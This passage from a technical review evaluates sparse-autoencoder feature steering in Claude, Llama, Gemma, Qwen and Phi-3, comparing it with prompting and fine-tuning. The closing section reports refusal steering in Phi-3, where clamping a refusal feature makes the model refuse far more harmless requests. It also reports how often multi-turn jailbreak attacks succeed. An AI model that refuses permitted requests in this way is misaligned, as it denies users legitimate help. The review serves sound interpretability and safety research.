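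Later results give the reply some support. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to find differences between language models' responses. One hypothesis was that Grok-4 explicitly asks users for more context or details, and the gap between it and the next model, GPT-5, was 45.6 points. The paper's co-authors include Nanda and Lewis Smith, who also co-authored DeepMind's negative results.

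*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses SAEs to find specific signs of AI-written text and reports that these signs make strong classifiers. Because the signs are readable, a person can check them and discard any that reflect only how the text was collected, as the full stops did in Kantamneni and colleagues' dataset.

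## Repeating Golden Gate Claude on open models

Golden Gate Claude is the best-known evidence that an SAE feature can steer a model, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat it on Claude. Two later studies tried to produce the same kind of behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, one with features for coffee and other everyday topics, the other with a feature for the Eiffel Tower. Both partly succeeded, but found steering harder to control than the original demonstration suggests.

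### What Anthropic published and withheld

The published description of the method is fairly complete. Templeton and colleagues clamped each feature on every token of the prompt and the reply. They usually tried values between −10 and 10 times the feature's highest activation in the training data, and the value that worked varied from feature to feature. In their examples, the bridge feature and a feature for scam emails are clamped to 10 times their maximums, and a feature for transit infrastructure to 5 times. Clamping a feature for AI assistants to −2 times its maximum was enough to make Claude call itself a person. At extreme values, such as 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, for example one token repeated indefinitely.

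The missing information is mostly about scale. Outsiders don't know how many layers Claude 3 Sonnet has or how long its activation vectors are, and Anthropic's announcement of the public demonstration doesn't give the steering strength, so they cannot convert "ten times the maximum" into an equivalent steering strength for another model.

### Anthropic's own follow-up

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested steering quantitatively rather than through examples, using 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political ideology. The work is not independent, since it comes from the same company and shares some authors with the original paper, but it is the only systematic test on the original model.

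The researchers tried nine steering factors between −20 and 20. They measured general ability with two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (general knowledge) and PubMedQA (medical research), and social bias with a third, BBQ. Steering between −5 and 5 reduced general ability only slightly, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. They called the range the "sweet spot" and were surprised that all 29 features shared it. Because they tested only nine factors, the edges of the range are approximate, and features with somewhat different limits could appear to have the same ones.

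Steering often had the expected effect within the range. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. Two features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, lowered bias scores in all nine BBQ categories.

Other effects were hard to predict from the features' labels. Moving the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The anti-abortion feature also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigration changed it by only 3.9 points. Anthropic calls these "off-target effects" and notes that researchers label features by what activates them rather than by their effect on the output.

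A measurement in the original paper is consistent with this. On two example prompts, Templeton and colleagues compared how strongly each feature fired with how much the output changed when they switched it off, and found a correlation of only about 0.12.

The follow-up covers only 29 of millions of features, uses only multiple-choice questions, and estimates each answer from 10 samples, which adds noise. The steering also affected how the model read the question, as well as how it answered. If the steering factors are in the original paper's units, Claude had already lost some of its general ability at the setting used in the bridge demonstration, which was 10 times the maximum.

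### A coffee feature that works

Ronge and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B. They used Llama Scope, a public collection with one SAE for each of the model's 32 layers. They took the feature descriptions, which OpenAI's o4-mini had written, from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAEs.

Their main example is a feature in layer 18 described as "mentions of coffee and related terms". On a passage about a café, it fired on "coffee", "espresso" and nearby words, but not on specialist terms such as "portafilter" or "crema". It also fired on German and Japanese translations of the passage, as the bridge feature did in other languages. To test specificity, the team wrote four sentences for each of the four levels on Templeton and colleagues' rating scale, from irrelevant to clearly about coffee. The feature's average and maximum activations both rose with each level.

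Steering also worked. The unsteered model continued "My favorite drink is" with margaritas and mojitos, but with a steering coefficient of 2 it wrote about coffee. With a coefficient of −2, it avoided the word "coffee" even where the prompt called for it. It completed a sentence about a breakfast item grown mainly in Brazil with "100% natural" instead of "100% Arabica coffee".

More abstract features also behaved as described. Turning up a feature for regret and sadness changed the continuation of "The best thing that ever happened to me was" from a declaration of love to "the day I lost my sight". A feature for lists turned an explanation of photosynthesis into a lettered list of pigments. This conceptual replication supports the basic claim that some features have recognisable meanings and can steer a model accordingly, and it shows that the effect is not specific to Claude or to Anthropic's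 SAEs.

### Labels that mislead

Other features did not match their descriptions. One in layer 29, described as "references to coffee", responds to the token "coff". It fired on "coffin" but not on the café passage, where "coffee" is a single token. With a steering coefficient of −20, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin" to complete a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral.

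When the same feature was turned up with coefficients of 10, 20 and 30, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with fluent text about coffee. At 50, it repeated "Coffe". A direction that makes words beginning with "coff" more likely would explain all of these results. The feature's description is wrong, but its effects are fairly predictable given the right one. The feature is also close to the model's output, where features may be more likely to concern particular words than ideas.

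A feature in layer 18 described as being about Morocco also fires on words such as "morsel" and "morals". Turning it up changed the answer to a question about a North African country from Algeria to Morocco, as the description predicts. But it also changed the continuation of "My day starts" to text full of the word "morning". Testing only the first prompt would have seemed to confirm the description.

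Another feature, described as "exposure to hazards or influential experiences", also fires on exposure in photography. Ronge and colleagues point out that such a failure could occur because the feature combines several concepts, because o4-mini described it badly, or because the steering itself failed.

Some features activate in ways their descriptions do not reveal. One described as about climate change was active on 96.7% of tokens. Another, for monetary values, reached an activation of 156 on the marker that opens every input, far above its values on ordinary text. Steering with the monetary feature still had roughly the expected effect, but the output was harder to control.

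### Context and near-duplicates

The team also tested how much a feature depends on the surrounding words. The layer 18 coffee feature fires on "coffee" even after a string of nonsense. A feature in layer 17 fires on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa", which is reasonable for a feature meant to cover coffee's origins. A third, described as "drinks, particularly wine and coffee", fires after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", even if the next word is "poison", but does not fire on "coffee" alone. These differences are not apparent from the descriptions. All the tests used short phrases, so they do not show how the features behave in longer passages.

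More than 150 features across the 32 layers have descriptions that mention coffee, including five in layer 18. The team wrote ten terms for each of those five descriptions, such as "Barista" and "Latte art" for the one about café culture, and checked which feature responded most strongly to each set. Only two of the five features responded most strongly to their own terms. The team concluded that descriptions are a poor way to distinguish similar features.

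The steered outputs suggest that the features do differ, especially at high coefficients. The feature for café culture produced cafés, laptops and places to sit and read, while the general coffee feature produced beans and grinders. The one for "coffee and its cultural significance" produced tea estates and grades of tea leaf. The test terms may also partly explain the poor result, since phrases such as "Espresso diplomacy" and "Caffeine capitalism" are unlike anything common in ordinary text.

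### Layer and strength

Three features, in layers 6, 19 and 29, share the description "references to coffee". Ronge and colleagues steered with each on the prompt "My favorite drink is", using coefficients from 1 to 50.

| Layer | Lowest coefficient with a fluent coffee answer | Highest coefficient with a fluent coffee answer | First breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | None | None | 5 |
| 19 | 5 | 20 | 30 |
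| 29 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

At a coefficient of 2, the layer 6 feature produced only a passing mention of coffee in an answer about cocktails. At 5, the output was almost entirely the word "coffee" repeated. Overall, it seemed to the team that steering early layers makes the output chaotic, steering late layers has little effect, and steering middle layers is the best compromise.

Small changes in steering strength sometimes had odd results. Without steering, the model's answer for its favourite sport was baseball. A tennis feature changed the answer to soccer at a coefficient of 1 and to tennis at 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at 5 but hot tea at 6. With a feature for "pigeons and airborne topics", the model's example of a bird changed from a hummingbird to an American robin, and raising the coefficient from 2 to 10 never produced a pigeon.

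### What chosen examples can establish

The 32 SAEs contain about a million features, and the paper discusses roughly twenty in detail. Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are not representative, but argue that a method meant for safety-critical use should not have failures that are so easy to find. That is a fair standard for safety, and a few counterexamples are enough to refute the idea that every labelled feature can be trusted. But the examples cannot show how often labels fail, because they were selected, as were the successes that the paper criticises Anthropic for presenting.

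Most of the steering results also rest on a single continuation of about 70 tokens for each setting. The team fixed the random seed, but the paper includes two different unsteered continuations of "My favorite drink is", one about mojito recipes and the other about drinking mojitos with friends, so some variation occurs even without steering. The switch from margaritas to coffee is too consistent across features and coefficients to be chance, but the shift from baseball to soccer could easily be. Repeating each setting with many seeds would show whether it is.

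### The Eiffel Tower Llama

In *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (2025), David Louapre of Hugging Face tried to make the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B as obsessed with the Eiffel Tower as Claude had been with the Golden Gate Bridge. Louapre measured results over hundreds of prompts instead of relying on isolated examples. Public SAEs existed for seven of the model's layers. In layer 15, near the middle, Louapre found one clear Eiffel Tower feature, whose highest recorded activation was 4.77.

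In the first attempts, the right steering strength depended heavily on the prompt. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at a coefficient of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

Louapre then tested a range of steering strengths, using 50 prompts at each. The feature's direction has length one, so the steering coefficient equals the length of the added vector. It can be compared directly with the length of the activations, which in this model is typically roughly the layer number, or about 15 in layer 15.

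At low steering strengths, the model behaved normally and never mentioned the tower. At around half the typical activation length, mentions of the tower rose, but fluency and relevance dropped abruptly. At higher strengths, the model stopped mentioning the tower and wrote strings such as "E E E E". The useful range was narrow, and even at the best strength some prompts worked while others failed completely.

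### A score with three parts

To choose the best strength, Louapre used a scoring method from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark on which SAE steering had done poorly. A language model grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions:

- **Concept inclusion:** does the answer refer to the Eiffel Tower?
- **Instruction following:** is it a reasonable answer to the prompt?
- **Fluency:** is it well written?

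If the grades are $c$, $i$ and $f$, the overall score is their harmonic mean:

$$H = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

The score is zero if any grade is zero. An unsteered model that never mentions the tower gets grades of 0, 2 and 2, which have an ordinary mean of 1.33. Using the ordinary mean as the score would have selected no steering as the best setting.

Louapre tested the steered model on 400 prompts, using the best steering strength from the sweep, and compared it with an unsteered model whose system prompt told it to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response. The steered model averaged 1.03 for concept inclusion, 1.35 for instruction following and 0.78 for fluency. Its overall score was 0.44, compared with 1.67 for the prompted model.

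The 0.44 looks like a mistake at first, because the harmonic mean of the three averages is much higher:

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{1.03} + \frac{1}{1.35} + \frac{1}{0.78}} \approx 1.0$$

This happens because the method calculates a harmonic mean for each answer before averaging over answers. Suppose one answer is fluent and relevant but doesn't mention the tower, with grades of 0, 2 and 2, and another is about the tower but barely readable, with grades of 2, 1 and 0. The average grades are 1, 1.5 and 1, and their harmonic mean is about 1.1. But each answer has a grade of 0, so each scores 0, and the average score is also 0.

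The low score therefore shows that answers seldom got good grades on all three questions. An answer without a zero scores at least 1, so an average of 0.44 means that at most 44% of the answers avoided a zero and at least 56% got a zero on one or more questions. Louapre also mentions that about 20% of prompts get a zero, but that would imply an average of at least 0.8, so the figure must describe a different set-up, probably the improved one below.

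The grades are imperfect. The judge sometimes did not count a mention of Paris or of a large metal structure as a reference to the tower, because it read answers very literally. Scores also varied widely between prompts. But with 400 answers for each model, a difference of about 14% of a standard deviation is statistically significant, and the gap between 0.44 and 1.67 is many times larger.

Prompting is clearly a better way than steering to get a chatbot to talk about the Eiffel Tower. This is consistent with Anthropic's claim about Golden Gate Claude, that being able to find and change a feature shows some understanding of the model's internal workings. But it matters to anyone who wants to use features to control a model in practice.

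### Clamping, and eight features at once

Louapre then tried several improvements. Clamping the feature instead of adding its direction increased mentions of the tower without lowering the other two grades. This agrees with Anthropic's choice to clamp, but Wu and colleagues had found clamping less effective on Google's Gemma models.

It is not obvious why clamping should help. Louapre suggests that it might stop the feature from rising too high once the model has started writing about the tower, or counteract other features that suppress the concept. Neither explanation fits well if the clamping follows Templeton and colleagues' formula. Preventing excessive values should mainly have improved fluency, which did not change. Under that formula, clamping adds $(c - f_i(x))\,d_i$. Since a feature's activation $f_i(x)$ is never negative, this is never larger than the $c\,d_i$ that simple addition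 would give, so clamping cannot counteract suppression more strongly than addition does.

A lower sampling temperature and a penalty on repeated tokens improved the steered model's fluency and instruction following. These changes reduce the side effects of steering but do not make the feature itself more precise.

The last attempt used several features together. If an SAE has split a concept into many features, steering toward it might require all of them, and activating one alone might put the model in an unnatural state. Louapre found 19 Eiffel Tower features, kept the eight in layers 11, 15, 19 and 23, and looked for the best combination of strengths with an automatic search that learns from each trial. Steering with two or eight features was only marginally better than steering with one. Fluency and instruction following improved, but concept inclusion fell slightly.

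The eight features may be redundant, since those in layers 15 and 19 share several of their most strongly activating texts. The search may also have missed the best combination, because the score it optimized is very noisy. Either way, the result gives little support to the idea that steering fails mainly because researchers use too few features.

### Why the coefficients disagree

Louapre noticed a puzzle in the numbers. According to the article, Anthropic used 5 to 10 times a feature's maximum activation. For the Eiffel Tower feature this would be

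$$5 \times 4.77 \approx 24 \quad \text{to} \quad 10 \times 4.77 \approx 48$$

Steering strengths above 20 almost always produced gibberish. The best strength was 9.5, only about twice the feature's maximum activation. Louapre could not explain how Claude had stayed coherent under much stronger steering.

Some of the confusion arises because the studies use "coefficient" for different quantities. The table shows what a coefficient of 2 would do to the Eiffel Tower feature under each convention.

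| Study | Meaning of the coefficient | Effect of a coefficient of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Final value, as a multiple of the maximum activation | Holds the feature at 9.54 |
| Ronge and colleagues, main text | Multiple of the feature's current value, added to that value | Triples the current value, so zero stays zero |
| Ronge and colleagues, appendix | Multiple of the feature's direction, added to the activation | Adds 2 units of the direction |
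| Louapre | Amount added, or final value when clamping | Adds 2 units, or holds the feature at 2 |

The paper by Ronge and colleagues describes steering in two incompatible ways, and the description in the appendix fits the results better. If steering only multiplied a feature's current value, it could not affect an inactive feature. But steering the list feature changed a text that began "Photosynthesis is characterized by", where there was no reason to expect the feature to be active. The team calls its useful range "qualitatively similar" to Anthropic's range of −5 to 5. The comparison can't be more precise because the two scales are different.

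Anthropic's follow-up describes steering as adding a constant amount of a feature's direction, but for details it refers readers to the original paper, which uses clamping. The two methods differ little for features that are usually inactive.

Louapre converted Anthropic's convention correctly, so a difference in units does not fully explain the difference in steering strengths. But the range of 5 to 10 is too narrow a summary of Anthropic's results. Templeton and colleagues also report successful steering at 2 and 3 times the maximum activation, so the best strength for the Eiffel Tower is not unusual by their standards. This still does not explain why the bridge feature worked at 10 times the maximum.

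One possibility is that the maximum activation is simply a poor unit. What probably matters to the model is how large the push is compared with the activation it changes. If $m$ is the feature's maximum activation, $k$ the multiple and $\lVert x \rVert$ the typical length of an activation, the relative size of the push is

$$r = \frac{k\,m}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

For the Eiffel Tower feature, $m / \lVert x \rVert$ is $4.77 / 15$, or about 0.32. Twice the maximum gives $r \approx 0.64$, and ten times gives $r \approx 3.2$, which would swamp the rest of the activation. If steering Claude also works best at an $r$ of around 0.64, ten times the maximum would be right for a feature whose maximum is about 6% of the typical activation length. That is plausible for a dictionary of 34 million features, in which several related features may together represent one landmark. Templeton and colleagues similarly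 suspected that they needed extreme values because they changed one feature where several related ones would normally fire together.

The outputs that Ronge and colleagues printed for the three "references to coffee" features allow a rough check. If activation lengths grow with the layer number in their model too, the features in layers 19 and 29 both gave fluent coffee answers at an $r$ between about 0.3 and 1.0, and the output from both had broken down by 1.7. The two ranges looked quite different when expressed as coefficients. The same coefficient would be a larger relative push in an early layer, which would partly explain the team's impression that early layers are chaotic and late layers unresponsive. This can't be the full explanation, because the layer 6 feature's output had already broken down at an $r$ of about 0.8. The $r$ needed also depends on the prompt. For the main coffee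 feature, in layer 18, an $r$ of only about 0.1 was enough to change the answer to a question about drinks, where coffee was already a likely answer.

Shrinkage could also contribute, since it would make "ten times the maximum" less than ten times the true maximum. The effect is probably small for strong activations. When a feature is active on its own, the loss in the original paper lowers its recorded strength by half the penalty coefficient of 5, or 2.5, regardless of its true strength. For an apparent factor of 10 to be a true factor of 2, the recorded maximum would have to be about 0.6 and the true maximum about 3.1, which would be very low for a feature as distinctive as the bridge.

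Louapre suggests that Claude's size might make it more robust, or that Anthropic chose an unusually suitable feature. The two also judged success differently. Anthropic needed a handful of entertaining conversations, while Louapre averaged scores over hundreds of ordinary requests and gave a zero to any answer that failed even one criterion. Claude with the feature set to 10 times its maximum might have scored badly on that test too, since Anthropic later measured a loss of ability beyond a factor of 5.

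Outside researchers could test the effect of model size by steering with comparable features in small and large versions of one open model. For Claude, Anthropic could resolve much of the puzzle by publishing a single ratio, the bridge feature's maximum activation divided by the typical length of an activation vector in that layer.

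## Whether feature steering beats simple baselines

Prompting easily beat feature steering in the Eiffel Tower experiment, but that experiment covered only one concept. Wu and colleagues had already compared the two methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers in two models, and SAEs did far worse than prompting and fine-tuning. Later papers argued that the test had used poorly chosen features, poor labels or the wrong steering strength.

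### The AxBench comparison

AxBench uses the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B (layers 10 and 20) and Gemma 2 9B (layers 20 and 31), with SAEs from Gemma Scope. The concepts come from Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions of the features in those SAEs, so each concept has a feature that supposedly represents it. The SAE method steers by adding that feature's decoder direction to the activations.

The other methods learn each concept from examples or receive it in words. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that express it, and the team added 72 ordinary responses from the model itself. The main competitors were:

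- Difference-in-means, the standard steering vector, computed here from the concept responses and the ordinary ones.
- LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights.
- ReFT-r1, the team's own method, which trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to produce it.
- Prompting, in which a language model writes an instruction to include the concept and the team places it before the user's request.

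The team tested each method on 10 everyday instructions per concept. For the steering methods, they tried 14 strengths, picked the best one for each concept using half of the instructions, and scored it on the other half. A language model graded the answers on the three-part scale from 0 to 2 that the Eiffel Tower experiment later reused.

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
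|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
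| Linear probe direction | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

By the same reasoning as for the Eiffel Tower score, the SAE average of 0.165 means that at most about one answer in six scored above zero on all three questions.

SAEs trail prompting and LoRA by a wide margin in every setting, but they do not always trail difference-in-means by much. Difference-in-means won 58.7% of the concept-by-concept comparisons with SAEs (counting ties as half a win), and only 52.2% at layer 31 of the larger model. SAEs also beat several methods trained on labelled examples, including the linear probe.

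The design tests the labels as well as the features. If Neuronpedia describes a feature wrongly, the competing methods still learn the described concept, but the SAE method steers towards something else and scores zero. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the result.

They tried to correct for this by using the training examples to search the whole dictionary for the feature that best detects each concept. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, but steering got slightly worse. A feature that reliably fires on a concept evidently does not always make the model write about it.

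### Features that detect and features that produce

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, use this distinction to select features. They give each feature an input score and an output score, both based on the 20 tokens that the feature promotes most. They find these tokens with the logit lens, which passes the feature's decoder direction straight to the model's output layer.

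For the input score, they collect sentences on which the feature fires strongly and take the most active token in each. The score is the share of those tokens that appear on the feature's list of 20. For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," while strongly amplifying the feature, and look at the listed token that the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, then

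$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

The vocabulary is so large that the bracketed term is close to 1 for any likely token, so in practice the output score is approximately the probability that the steered model gives to the feature's best word.

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering produced "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it turned "She saw" into a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

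Features in the first half of the model mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third had high output scores. Few features scored high on both, and those tended to produce words associated with the concept instead of the concept itself. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model repeat "lenses".

When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, the steered texts contained an average of 1.1–1.4 of the listed tokens, compared with 0.5–0.6 before filtering. This test is partly circular because the output score already measures whether amplifying the feature produces a token from the same list. AxBench is a better test because its judge grades whole answers. The table gives their AxBench results on Gemma 2 9B beside the original ones.

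| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference-in-means, original | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1, original | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, original | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, original | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement over the original AxBench scores. But Arad and colleagues' rerun scored higher than the original even before filtering, which they attribute to a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge. The filter raised that unfiltered score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. It accounts for about 70% of the total gain at layer 20 but only a quarter at layer 31.

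The filter also removes concepts from the average, because AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, but the scores for LoRA and the other methods still cover all 500 concepts. A user who wants one of the removed concepts learns from the filter only that its feature probably won't work.

A later outside test was less favourable. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of selecting features on 500 AxBench pairs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, measuring the steering score at different levels of coverage (the share of concepts kept). The paper's own method uses an AI agent to investigate both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output. It did 30.5% better than filtering by output score but only 23.2% better than no filter, which implies that filtering by output score did about 6% worse than no filter. The model and layer differ from those in the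 table, so this doesn't refute the earlier gain, but it shows that filtering by output score doesn't always help.

### Why detection does not predict steering

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a general reason why detection is a poor guide. Ordinary text shows how a model's output varies with the activations that occur in that text, but steering produces different activations.

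Suppose the activations have two coordinates that are always equal in ordinary text, $x_1 = x_2$. The output could then be $2x_1$, $2x_2$ or $x_1 + x_2$, and all three would give the same values on ordinary text. But adding 1 to the first coordinate alone would raise the output by 2, 0 or 1, respectively. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this for any score based only on activations and outputs, including correlations and probe coefficients.

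Someone with access to the model's weights can instead calculate the gradient of the output, $\nabla F$, which describes how the output responds to a small change in each coordinate. For an intervention that adds $\Delta$ to the activations $H$, the average effect is approximately

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)\right]$$

Computing the gradient takes one backward pass per prompt. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, the gradient correctly predicted whether switching off a feature would raise or lower the probability of the right answer in 91% to 97% of cases where there was an effect. Linear probes were right in only 17% to 35% of those cases. Their rates are probably so far below half partly because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change for a feature that is inactive there.

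The gradient is a local measure and the tasks had short, known answers, so these results don't show that the gradient can find features for steering long, fluent texts. They do explain why the best detectors in AxBench steered no better. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found, for several steering methods and tasks, that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores does not work best.

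### New labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced Neuronpedia's descriptions with tags that people had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, including cooking, law, physics and sports. They used Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32, with SAEs of about 131,000 features. For each forum, they proceeded as follows:

1. Measure the share of tokens in each post on which a feature fires, and predict that the post has a given tag if this share exceeds a threshold.
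2. Compare the predictions with the real tags.
3. Discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001.
4. Keep the 50 best-matching pairs of feature and tag.
5. Clamp each feature at 20 different strengths on 20 instructions, choosing the strength on some of the instructions and scoring it on the others.

The comparison in step 2 uses a modified F1 score, which balances missed posts against false alarms:

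$$F = \max_{\tau} \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1 - \pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1 - \pi)}$$

Here $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of correct predictions, false alarms and misses, $\tau$ is the threshold from step 1, and $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag. The team set $\pi_0$ to 0.001, so for a tag on 1% of posts, a false alarm counts about ten times as much as in the ordinary F1 score. This favours features that fire often in posts about the topic but seldom fire as often in other posts.

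Steering with features from several of the forums scored roughly 0.6, about the same as the LoRA reference from AxBench but below prompting. In one successful example, the team clamped a feature tagged "alcohol" and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. The model correctly answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. It scored 1 for fluency and 2 on each of the other two measures, for an overall score of 1.5. With a feature tagged "China" clamped, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The concept was clearly present, but the answer got a zero for ignoring the question.

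### Where the gain comes from

Jørgensen and Hansen changed several things at once, so their headline comparison does not show which of them mattered.

Tuning the strength separately for each feature probably explains little of the difference from AxBench's results. The new study states that AxBench used a single strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues state in the AxBench paper that they chose it independently for every concept. The new study used more instructions to choose each strength, which should make the choice less noisy. But when it steered with 100 random Neuronpedia features under their original labels, the scores were largely consistent with AxBench's.

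Easier concepts explain part of the improvement. Prompting also scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with Neuronpedia's descriptions, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understands the simpler labels better. They took the LoRA score from AxBench and did not train LoRA on the new tags, so their "on par with LoRA" result compares SAEs on simple topics such as dinosaurs and alcohol with LoRA on Neuronpedia's more awkward concepts.

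But easier concepts can't be the whole explanation. On the judge's concept grade alone, the gap between feature steering and prompting mostly closed with the new labels. If the labels had only become easier for the model and the judge, prompting should have benefited too, and the gap wouldn't necessarily have narrowed.

Some of the gain also comes from selecting good features, whatever their labels. The selected features still steered better than random ones with their original Neuronpedia labels restored, even without the output-score filter. The filter and a sparser SAE each added only a modest amount.

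This result can be reconciled with AxBench, where choosing features by detection did not help. Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for each of 500 given concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen could choose both the concept and the feature and keep only the best matches. Even 50 pairs from each of the 11 forums would use less than 0.5% of one dictionary. Jørgensen and Hansen's study shows that SAEs contain some features that steer well and that people can find them without steering every feature, but not that an SAE has a good feature for every concept a user might need.

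The judge adds uncertainty in the other direction, because its errors lower the score of any method that expresses a concept indirectly. For example, it gave a concept score of zero to an answer that repeated "hypertrophy" when the feature was labeled "training", and to a Spanish code comment when the label was "spain". The team failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the Llama Scope SAEs, so the improvement has so far appeared only on Gemma 2.

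### Labels that hold at one strength

Anthropic had already noted that labels describe what activates a feature, not what the feature does to the output. Liu and colleagues measured how often the two differ, using features in Gemma 2 2B for which they could reliably describe both the input and output meanings. The two meanings were not equivalent for 70.7% of these features. For example, a feature might fire on "cat" but promote "cute" and "lovely".

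Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, show that the effect can also change with the steering strength. They studied a feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B that fires on disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If the feature's function were to produce disclaimers, turning it up should produce more of them. They asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" and counted disclaimers in 96 answers at each strength.

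| Amount of the feature's direction added | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% |
| −500 | 72.9% |
| 0 | 87.5% |
| +500 | 34.4% |
| +1000 | 0% |

At +500, about a third of the average activation length on the prompts used, the model often dropped the disclaimer and wrote in a contemplative voice, saying that it was "deep in contemplation and introspection". However, only 12 of the 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering, so much of the change happened as the text was already breaking down.

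A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gives cleaner evidence. When the team turned it down by 200, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, as expected from the feature's label. But the share written in the first person plural ("we") rose from 5.6% to 100%, which was not expected from the label. The vocabulary stayed almost as varied as in unsteered text, and 88.9% of the answers passed the repetition test.

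Such switches may be rare. The team screened the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen and found no other coherent switch, though they note that the text had already deteriorated at strengths high enough to change the model's voice. At some settings, the text passed standard checks for loops and very short answers even though its variety of words was a third of normal. Studies that rely on those checks may therefore overstate the range of strengths that work.

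The same study found effects that tests of single features miss. Turning down any one of three features related to philosophy and the self left a tomato soup recipe intact, but turning down all three at once produced recipes with placeholders, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+". By a strict check, 7 of 72 answers contained such placeholders, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the team added random directions that distorted the activations by a similar amount. Matching the size of the distortion helps separate the effect of a particular direction from the effect of any large change. Five other sets of three features produced no placeholders in 360 answers, although they damaged the text in other ways.

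### Costs to unrelated abilities

AxBench penalises steering that makes an answer irrelevant or clumsy, but it does not test whether the model can still answer factual questions or do arithmetic. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) measured this for steering intended to make a model safer, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on layer 6 of Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini and looked for features that were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. They then clamped the feature that most increased refusals of harmful requests.

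| Measure | No intervention | System prompt | Feature clamped at 10 | Feature clamped at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe requests refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Success of attacks over several turns | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

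Steering the feature had the effect its label described, but the model also refused far more harmless requests. The drop in the last two rows is more surprising because the team found no refusals among the benchmark answers. The model got more questions wrong, and on MMLU it chose option C much more often than the others. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so little of the model's measured knowledge remained at a clamp value of 12.

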